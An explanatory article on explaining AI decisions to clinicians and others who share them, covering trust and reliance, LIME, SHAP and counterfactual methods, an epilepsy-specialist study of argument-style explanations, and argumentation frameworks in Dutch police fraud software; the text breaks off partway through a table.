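# Explaining AI decisions to the people who share them

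## What an explanation of an AI decision is for

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output, in a form they can use. Much of it concerns decisions that a person and a system make together. For example, a dermatologist looks at a magnified photograph of a mole to judge whether it is a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a naevus (a benign mole). A diagnostic model classifies the same photograph. The dermatologist sees the model's output, follows or overrules it, and is responsible for the result.

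In a hybrid human-AI system, a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision. *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios* (Ho, de Boer and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter condition for hybrid intelligence, which is that the combination must expand human intellect rather than replace it. One has to test whether a particular pairing does this. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with a model that gave detailed explanations in the terms of their own field. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of naevi they got right) was a modest 2.8 percentage points higher than with a model that gave no explanations. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024),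 had reported that such explanations made clinicians more trusting and more confident, but this does not guarantee better diagnoses.

Transparency means showing people that a system is in use, how it works and why it gave a particular output. A hospital that tells patients a model has read their scans, and publishes the model's error rates, is being transparent even if it does not explain any single diagnosis. Explanation is narrower and means giving a person information about why the system produced a particular output. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question and distinguishes it from a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Suppose a model flags a mole because of a ruler next to it in the photograph, but the accompanying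 text cites the mole's irregular border. The border may be a good reason for concern, but the text misstates why the model flagged the mole. It lacks faithfulness, which is researchers' term for how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output.

### Who needs the explanation

Doctors and patients both ask for explainability, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024), but they need different things from it. The dermatologist has little time and needs to know whether to accept this output for this patient. The patient wants to understand the result and, if it looks wrong, to have something definite to dispute. Contestability is the possibility of challenging a decision or its reasons in a way that can change the result. It matters even more when the affected person has no part in the decision, as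 when a company refuses a customer a contract.

Developers and auditors look for faults across many outputs. One image classifier, for example, recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures in its training data. An explanation that exposes such a shortcut is what an auditor wants, even if it is technical. Miller warns against letting this group set the standard for everyone else, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it helps a layperson.

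### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to the output. For a photograph, the result is usually a heat map over the pixels. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable tools for skin cancer, of which 17 used image-based explanations of this general kind and only eight used text built on concepts that dermatologists know. A heat map highlights a region, but the doctor still has to work out what about that region mattered.

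A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have classified this mole as a naevus if its border had been regular. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) discusses the proposal by Wachter and colleagues, who intended such explanations for people subject to algorithmic decisions. They suit someone refused a loan better than a patient, because a borrower can sometimes pay off a debt, but a patient can't change the border of a mole.

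Explanation by similar examples shows earlier cases that resemble the current one, with their known outcomes. Doctors are used to reasoning from precedent. But two images that are similar by the model's measure may have little in common medically.

A plain-language rationale is a few sentences that give reasons for the output. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read. Language models can now write one for any answer, including a wrong answer, and fluent prose is no evidence that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output.

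An argument-based explanation gives reasons for a conclusion and, in its full form, the objections to it and the replies to them. Ho and colleagues describe it as a game between a proponent, who opens with a claim, and an opponent, who attacks it. The proponent must then find an argument that defeats the attack, and so on. For the mole, the proponent might cite the irregular border as evidence of melanoma. The opponent might object that all of this patient's moles have irregular borders, and the proponent might reply that only this one has grown since last year. Formally, this is an argumentation framework, a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose links show which arguments attack, or in some versions support, others. In 2022, Ho and colleagues wrote that nobody had thoroughly investigated how far such explanations make a hybrid system more transparent or trustworthy to its users.

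### How people explain things to one another

Miller complained that explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. He surveyed more than 250 publications from those fields. Three of his findings have shaped much of the later work.

Someone who asks why P happened nearly always wants to know why P happened rather than Q. P is called the fact, and Q, which is often left unspoken, is called the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut. It doesn't explain why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would be a reason to do either. For AI, the advantage of a contrastive explanation is that it can be shorter than a complete one. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary classifier of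 spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to cite eight legs instead of six, whereas a complete explanation of the label "spider" would also have to cover wings, eyes and stingers.

The difficulty is that the system has to find out which foil the person has in mind. A dermatologist surprised by the output "melanoma" may want to know why it was not "naevus", or why the same mole was classified as a naevus a year ago, and these questions need different answers. Counterfactual explanations are one attempt to provide contrastive answers, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits the point about contrast with inspiring many researchers to work on them. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, hold that some why-questions have no foil, because people who are merely curious want to see how a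 fact came about. This exception probably matters little for shared decisions, where people usually ask because an output surprised them.

People also explain selectively, picking one or two causes out of many. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they cite a faulty seal because it was abnormal, and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere because everybody knows about it. Yet the oxygen was certainly a cause, and the seal only a likely one. Extra information can even do harm. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, participants predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, and irrelevant details about him pulled their predictions towards the middle, as if the details had weakened the evidence.

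However, leaving things out of an explanation can make the system harder to understand. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. The users who received correct and complete explanations understood best how the recommender worked, but they had to put in more effort. A doctor with one mole to judge may prefer a short explanation, but a doctor who will use the model for years has reason to read the full one at least once.

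Finally, explanation is conversational. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that it follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk, which are to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In one experiment, participants explained why a boy called George had assaulted someone in a school fight. They chose different causes depending on whether they believed the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. A heat map that looks the same to every user cannot adapt to what each user knows. Antaki and Leudar also found that most of the statements people make while explaining serve to back up a claim. Argument is therefore a large part of ordinary explanation, which gives argument-based methods some psychological support. That support is limited, because the finding concerns how people talk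 and doesn't show whether arguments help them make better decisions.

An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked participants to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several at once. They tended to choose the single disease even when she gave them base rates that made the combination more likely, though the preference was weaker than without those figures. Miller points out that the person hearing an explanation may want to understand a decision, while the explanation's designer wants her to trust it. A less likely but more convincing story might work better for gaining her trust, which would be dangerous in a diagnostic tool.

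### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, which they measure by whether she follows it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A doctor who thinks little of a model may still follow it at the end of a long shift because she has no time to do otherwise. Another may admire the model but overrule it because she is confident in her own judgment. After reviewing 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

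People over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. More trust is therefore not a goal in itself. If an explanation makes a doctor more willing to accept whatever the model outputs, she will accept more of its correct diagnoses and more of its mistakes, and whether patients are better off depends on the balance between the two.

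Some researchers define over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person first had the right answer and then gave it up for the system's wrong one. If the person's first answer matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues reply that many real decisions don't include this first step, and that people may cling to a guess once they have made it.

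### When following the system less is better

For a task with two possible answers, a simple identity links reliance to the quality of decisions. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Agreement is the share of its correct answers that the person follows, and error recovery is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. Then:

team accuracy = p × (agreement with correct advice) + (1 − p) × (error recovery)

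The first term counts the AI's correct answers that the person accepted, and the second counts the wrong ones that she corrected. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same identity as correct adherence plus correct overriding. As an example, suppose two teams each decide 100 cases with an AI that is right in 60% of cases, the accuracy set in the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026).

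| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Right decisions | Advice followed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% agreement, 20% recovery | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62 | 86 |
| 80% agreement, 40% recovery | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 64 | 72 |

The second team follows the system in 14 fewer cases. It rejects six of the system's correct answers and corrects eight of its wrong ones, so it gets two more cases right.

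The result depends on the AI's accuracy, p. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same two patterns of behaviour give 83 right decisions for the more compliant team and 76 for the other. In this example, the two teams do equally well when the AI is right two thirds of the time. It also matters which advice people reject. Someone who followed the 60% system in 72 cases picked at random would expect only about 54 right decisions, fewer than the 60 they would get by always following it. Correcting over-reliance therefore requires people to tell good advice from bad, not just to be more suspicious of the system.

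Accuracy alone can hide differences in how people use an AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise a team's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow the advice in 30% of cases, down from 50%, and never when it is wrong. With the second, they follow it in 90% of cases, and they are mistaken every time they overrule it. A study that reported only accuracy would make the two look equally good.

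Both teams in the table beat the AI's score of 60, but complementary performance requires a team to do better than both the person alone and the system alone. If the doctor would have got 70 right unaided, both arrangements have made her less accurate. A small sample can also make a team look better than it is. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and who follows seven out of ten recommendations from a system with 70% accuracy, has an 18% chance of outscoring it by luck.

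The identity holds when every case has a known right answer, the person makes the final choice in each, and all three rates come from the same set of cases. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, but with more, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another, so error recovery has to count correct replacements rather than rejections. Real diagnosis often involves more than two options, since a lesion that is not a melanoma may be any of several other things. The identity also weighs all errors equally, although a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Forecasts made with it need care because people's behaviour changes with the system. They tend to over-rely on accurate systems and under-rely on poor ones, so a better model may change agreement and recovery as well as p.

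*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability, or the joint performance of person and system. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on trust and on tests of actual understanding. Success on one measure evidently does not guarantee success on the others, so there are three questions to ask of any explanation: whether the people who receive it understand and accept it, whether they make better decisions with it than without it, and whether it leads them to trust the system more where it is usually right and less where it is not.

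## Epilepsy specialists rate three kinds of explanation

When someone suddenly loses consciousness and then recovers, a doctor usually has to work out afterwards what happened. The three main possibilities are an epileptic seizure, a syncope (a faint caused by a brief shortage of blood to the brain), and a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological causes. The symptoms have often gone by the time the patient reaches a hospital, and no single symptom is conclusive. Doctors therefore combine weak evidence for one diagnosis with reasons to exclude the other two. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to examine what specialists think of AI explanations written as short arguments.

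Eight physicians from two German hospitals each read reports on ten real patients, of whom four had epileptic seizures, three had syncopes and three had psychogenic seizures. One report describes a patient who felt dizzy during a game of Monopoly, got up to go to the toilet and blacked out for less than 20 seconds. For each case, the physicians first gave their own diagnosis, explained it in their own words and rated how sure they were. They then read three explanations generated from an AI model. They rated each from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and on whether they would use something similar with a colleague. The researchers later interviewed them about the results.

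The model was a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables linked by probabilities. Risk factors in the top layer make the three diseases more or less likely, and the diseases make symptoms more or less likely. Given one patient's findings, the network computes a probability for each diagnosis. It had 36 variables, and its probabilities were learned from questionnaires about 300 patients and from 32 hospital letters. The ten study cases came from these letters, so the network had apparently been trained on them. The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy.

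### How the methods find their reasons

To find the most influential findings, Liedeker and colleagues used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a feature attribution method introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. It makes many altered copies of one patient's record, each with a random selection of findings removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original record. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

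ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the model, x is the patient, and g is a candidate from the family G of simple models. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice can be a cap on the number of features. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of findings that remain in it, and πₓ(z) is its weight, which shrinks as the copy gets further from x.

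Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% probability of syncope because of two findings: the attacks happen only when she is standing, and lying down helps. The probability falls to 50% without the second finding, 30% without the first, and 20% without either. A linear model is then fitted to these four versions of the record, with each missing finding halving a version's weight. The best fit gives standing a coefficient of 0.50 and lying down a coefficient of 0.30, so standing is the more influential finding. But the linear model predicts about 87% for the complete record instead of 90%, because the two findings reinforce each other and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that.

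LIME could try every combination of two findings, but with 36 it has to sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the case in question. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits the sampled copies and showing the user that estimate.

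The other common attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. SHAP adds the findings one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose the four probabilities above are the model's expected outputs when each finding is known or unknown. Standing adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, for an average of 45. Lying down adds 10 or 40, for an average of 25. The two averages add up to the 70 points between 20% and 90%. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values satisfy all three of their conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the model's output.

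A counterfactual search turns the problem round. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, hold the model fixed and look for the nearest altered record x′ that gets a different result:

argmin over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output is close to the desired output y′, and the second is small when the altered record is close to the real one. The search raises λ until the output is near enough to y′. The distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature usually varies. Minimizing d tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

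The search can produce a record that no real person could have. When Wachter and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted law students' grades, it set race, which the data coded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the nearest counterfactuals changed black students' race to white, but never the reverse, which exposed a bias in the model.

Liedeker and colleagues ran their search with Alibi Explain, an open-source library. Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances* documents the library's basic method, which starts from the original record and loosely follows the 2017 proposal. The library also contains more elaborate methods, and the researchers don't specify in their paper which method they used.

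### Three texts for one patient

LIME and the counterfactual search return features and values, which the researchers turned into sentences using three templates. The table simplifies the templates and paraphrases the texts that the physicians read about one patient with syncope. An EEG is a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

| Explanation | Template | For the patient with syncope |
|---|---|---|
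| Attribution | Because of A and B, X is the most likely diagnosis. | The attacks come only when the patient stands or walks, and lying down can bring relief, so syncope is very likely. |
| Counterfactual | With A and B, Y would be most likely. With C and D, Z would be. | If the attacks had clear triggers and varied a lot in their course, a psychogenic seizure would be most likely. If the EEG had signs typical of epilepsy and the attacks did not start only from standing or walking, an epileptic seizure would be. |
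| Exclusion | A and B make Y very unlikely. C and D make Z very unlikely. | There are no clear triggers and no signs of epilepsy in the EEG, which makes an epileptic seizure very unlikely. There is no known psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movement, which makes a psychogenic seizure very unlikely. |

The attribution text did not always contain the two findings LIME had ranked highest. If the medical experts had not listed a finding as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked one that was on the list. This probably made the texts more plausible to doctors, but it made them less faithful to the network. If the network had relied on something medically irrelevant, as the imaginary mole classifier relied on a ruler, the explanation would have concealed it.

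The paper also quotes two of the physicians on the same patient. One noted that the attacks came only while standing and walking and that sitting down helped, which is almost the same as the attribution text. The other listed "provoking factors" among the reasons for syncope, although the exclusion text gave the absence of clear triggers as a reason against epilepsy. This physician's account and the system's seem to conflict on a basic fact of the case, whether the attacks had clear triggers.

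### What the specialists thought

The attribution texts scored highest on every scale. The physicians found all three kinds at least moderately comprehensible, with median ratings above 3, but the counterfactual and exclusion texts scored further below the attribution texts on plausibility. The physicians considered the attribution texts moderately complete and the other two kinds rather incomplete. This surprised the researchers, because those two also covered the rival diagnoses. In the example above, they contain four findings each, while the attribution text contains two. Evidently a text can include more findings and still omit what a specialist considers decisive.

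The physicians were much less favourable when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague. Most gave low scores to all three kinds, although a few would have used any of them.

The specialists gave low marks to the system's exclusion texts, which is puzzling because they regularly argued by exclusion themselves. In their own explanations, they most often called the case typical of a disease. Excluding the other diagnoses was the second most common pattern, and listing symptoms was the third. They often combined two of these, for example by calling the attack typical and adding that nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

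Liedeker and colleagues think this happened because the reasons, though right in form, were not specific enough to the patient. The syncope example supports this view. Many people with epilepsy have a normal EEG between seizures, so a normal EEG and a lack of triggers are weak grounds for calling epilepsy very unlikely. The templates also could not express that a case is typical. That would require comparing the whole course of an attack with the usual course of the disease, which is impossible with only two selected findings.

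In the interviews, the physicians gave two main reasons for their reluctance. They had not been told how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was, so they did not feel able to trust either. They also disliked getting the same kinds of text for every patient, since they expected an ambiguous case to need a different explanation from an obvious one. Some suggested more detail for less experienced doctors. Some wanted graphics and patient statistics, but others thought these would overload them.

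The complaint about uncertainty seems fair, especially since LIME's inventors had proposed nine years earlier to show users how well an explanation fits. It is less clear whether such information would improve diagnoses. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found only two that had tested showing clinicians the AI's level of certainty. In one, this improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's certainty was shown as high, possibly because they stopped checking.

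### What the design leaves open

The study had only eight participants, from two departments. The researchers argue that experienced specialists have little time and that their expertise makes their answers representative. That is a reasonable defence of the interviews, where a good objection is useful even if only one specialist raises it. It is a weaker defence of the ranking, which the paper presents in box plots without a statistical test. One or two participants who strongly disliked counterfactuals could have changed the ranking.

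The study also measured the physicians' opinions of the explanations rather than any effect on their decisions. They diagnosed each patient before they saw any explanation, and nobody asked them to reconsider afterwards. They had little room to improve anyway, because all of them chose the correct diagnosis unaided in eight of the ten cases. The study therefore cannot show whether any of the explanations would have helped a less experienced doctor or led a good one to make a mistake.

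The "arguments" are also thin. Each text gives reasons on one side only, without the objections and replies found in the Dutch police's fraud system. In the Monopoly case, an earlier EEG had looked suspicious for epilepsy, which is an obvious objection to a diagnosis of syncope. The report also contains the reply that the suspicious waves can be read as a harmless pattern of drowsiness. None of the three templates has room for this exchange, though it is probably what a colleague would want to hear about.

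All three texts took the form of an argument, so the study compares the content that different methods supply, not the effect of presenting it as an argument. To test that effect, researchers would have to present the same findings to some doctors as a plain list, to others as a one-sided argument, and to others with objections and replies. They could also drop the recommendation and give only the evidence for and against each diagnosis, as Miller suggests. Liedeker and colleagues mention this idea but did not try it.

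### Do other clinicians prefer attribution too?

Later studies mostly agree that clinicians like attribution. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. The participants saw attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules for five synthetic patients. Attributions did most to improve their trust in the model and their understanding of both the model and the explanation. Attributions also had the most effect on which findings the participants ranked as important, which is at least a measure of behaviour. Nearly half preferred to see several kinds of explanation together.

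However, the attribution displays had an advantage because they often contained more features than the counterfactual or the rule. They showed the five most influential features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient. The model also classified all five patients as high risk, and the specialists did not have to spot a false alarm.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals likewise preferred SHAP's bar charts for routine use. Many valued counterfactuals but thought them too complex and slow for everyday work, and wanted them available on request for doubtful or high-stakes predictions. I think a simple ranking makes this use too easy to dismiss, because doctors most need an explanation when they doubt a prediction.

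The preference isn't universal. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and they saw altered images, which may be easier to understand than a sentence about two hypothetical findings.

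### When researchers measure decisions

Doctors' ratings of explanations may not show whether the explanations affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple feature attribution. The AI's suggestions shifted their prescriptions, but adding the attribution had no further influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them.

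*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. US regulators had called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from model errors. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

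Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw only the predictions, and the others also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

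| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (the rounded figures in the table differ by 2.2), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would have made up only about two thirds of the loss.

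In the example published in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat map highlights bones instead of lungs because the model relied on the patient's age, and bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who didn't have it. An explanation can therefore point to the fault without helping a reader who doesn't realise what the highlighted region means. A sentence stating that the model had relied on age might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

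That test used image classifiers and heat maps in 2022 and early 2023. More recent results for images are only slightly more encouraging. In one study from the 2026 imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also had heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The dermatologists' gain in the 2025 melanoma study was also modest.

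Language models have since made it easy to explain a diagnosis in prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked unaided. The other three received output from GPT-4, an old model by then. One got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, one got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

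| GPT-4's output | Its own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the unaided group | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The results are ranges because the researchers separated wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify errors. Their figures support this in comparison with a ranked list, but not with a bare diagnosis, since doctors followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis.

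Part of the gain may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis, which would add five percentage points to the accuracy of a doctor who followed its advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the output was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, though this also removed the cases where the advice mattered most. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced complementary performance.

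The radiologists rated the help as about equally useful in all formats, even though those with the ranked list followed far more wrong diagnoses. If the researchers had collected only ratings, as in the epilepsy study, they would have missed this difference.

Epilepsy research still lacks a comparable experiment. *EpiScreen* (2026) presents a language-model system that detects epilepsy from clinical notes. It compares clinicians working alone with clinicians who saw both the system's predictions and the sentences that most influenced those predictions. No group saw only the predictions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

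Results across medicine are mixed. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found that it improved, six found no effect and two found that it got worse. Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's wrong advice. Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The rest were surveys or simulations that didn't affect any patient's treatment.

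## Explaining a fraud finding with arguments at the Dutch police

In the epilepsy study, a Bayesian network computed the diagnosis and the researchers turned some of its inputs into sentences afterwards. Some software at the Dutch police instead reaches a conclusion by building arguments and counterarguments, so an explanation can consist of parts of that reasoning. AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex (2021), in *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, report that the force uses several such applications, which both police analysts and citizens may use. They handle high-volume work, which leaves officers more time for tasks that need human attention.

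*Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) describes four applications in Daphne Odekerken's research at Utrecht University for the Dutch police. One is a system that questions people who report online trade fraud. Another is a dashboard on which officers and software together classify fraudulent webshops. The other two are a search tool for types of crime and a flexible to-do list for officers.

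People who report online trade fraud have usually paid for something and received nothing, or not what the seller promised. The software turns their description of what happened into facts, such as "the buyer paid" and "no parcel arrived", and applies rules to these facts. If the conclusion still depends on something they have not mentioned, the software prompts them for it.

### Rules with exceptions

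Most rules about fraud have exceptions. If a buyer has paid and nothing has arrived, the seller may be a fraudster, but the parcel may also be stuck in a depot. Researchers call such a rule defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion until an exception turns up. A new fact can therefore remove a conclusion and another can restore it, whereas in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added.

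*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) shows how this works for the tool that identifies fraudulent webshops. Borg and Bex adjusted the rules for publication, partly to make the example more interesting and also because the real system is confidential. In their version, the police normally investigate a shop when someone files a complaint about it. If they investigate and the shop's web address looks suspicious, it counts as fraudulent.

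Both rules have an exception, and each exception has its own exception. A complaint does not lead to an investigation if the complainant has withdrawn it, but the complainant cannot withdraw it if the police know the shop's owner. A suspicious address does not show fraud if it is registered with the chamber of commerce, but it no longer counts as registered if the registration recently ended.

### When to stop asking questions

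The police intake software stops asking a citizen questions once its conclusion is stable, meaning that no further answer could change it.

For example, suppose someone has filed a complaint under the webshop rules, but the address doesn't look suspicious. No rule can then lead to a finding of fraud, so the system doesn't need information about withdrawals, registrations or the owner. If the address does look suspicious, the complaint stands and the address is not on the register, then the finding of fraud is stable, because the two remaining facts (that the police know the owner, and that a registration recently ended) only matter as replies to objections that nobody can raise.

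Stability can be tested by trying every possible combination of answers, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four open yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Odekerken's work therefore uses approximate algorithms. If they err, they should err towards asking, because an unnecessary question takes the citizen a minute, while stopping too early could settle a complaint wrongly.

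Stability also means only that no answer to a question on the system's list would change the conclusion. If the citizen knows something relevant that no rule mentions, the system will not ask about it, and the conclusion will still count as stable.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

To decide which conclusions survive all the exceptions, the method uses a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's idea was to ignore what arguments contain and look only at which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair

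AF = ⟨Args, Att⟩

where Args is a set of arguments and Att is a set of ordered pairs. If the pair (a, b) is in Att, then a attacks b.

Take three arguments about an online sale. Argument a is that the seller is a fraudster because nothing arrived. Argument b is that a postal strike has delayed the parcel, so the missing parcel proves nothing. Argument c is that the strike ended before the buyer placed the order. Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. Most people would accept c, reject b and therefore accept a again. Dung's definitions produce this result in a few steps:

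- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. The set {a, c} is conflict-free, while {a, b} is not.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The set {c} defends a, because c attacks b.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set {a} is not admissible, because it has no answer to b. The set {a, c} is.
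- An admissible set is a complete extension if it also contains every argument that it defends. The set {c} falls short, because it defends a but leaves it out.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. A preferred extension is a complete extension to which one cannot add anything, so there may be several.

In this example {a, c} is the only complete extension, so it is both grounded and preferred. Grounded and preferred extensions can differ when arguments attack each other. Suppose the dates are unclear, so that b also attacks c. Then there are two preferred extensions, {b} and {a, c}, which represent the two coherent views of the sale. The grounded extension is empty because neither view prevails over the other.

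A cautious reasoner accepts an argument only if it belongs to every preferred extension (skeptical acceptance), while a bolder one accepts it if it belongs to at least one (credulous acceptance). Argument a is credulously but not skeptically accepted.

### The webshop as a graph

Borg and Bex apply their rules to a shop for which all six possible facts are on file, including those that favour the owner. This produces twelve arguments, of which six state a fact and six apply a rule.

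| Argument | Claim | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Someone filed a complaint. | fact |
| A2 | The complainant withdrew the complaint. | fact |
| A3 | The web address looks suspicious. | fact |
| A4 | The address is on the register. | fact |
| A5 | The police know the owner. | fact |
| A6 | The registration recently ended. | fact |
| B1 | The police investigate the shop. | A1 |
| B2 | The complaint does not lead to an investigation. | A2 |
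| B3 | The complainant cannot withdraw the complaint. | A5 |
| B4 | The shop is fraudulent. | B1 and A3 |
| B5 | The suspicious address does not show fraud. | A4 |
| B6 | The address is not on the register. | A6 |

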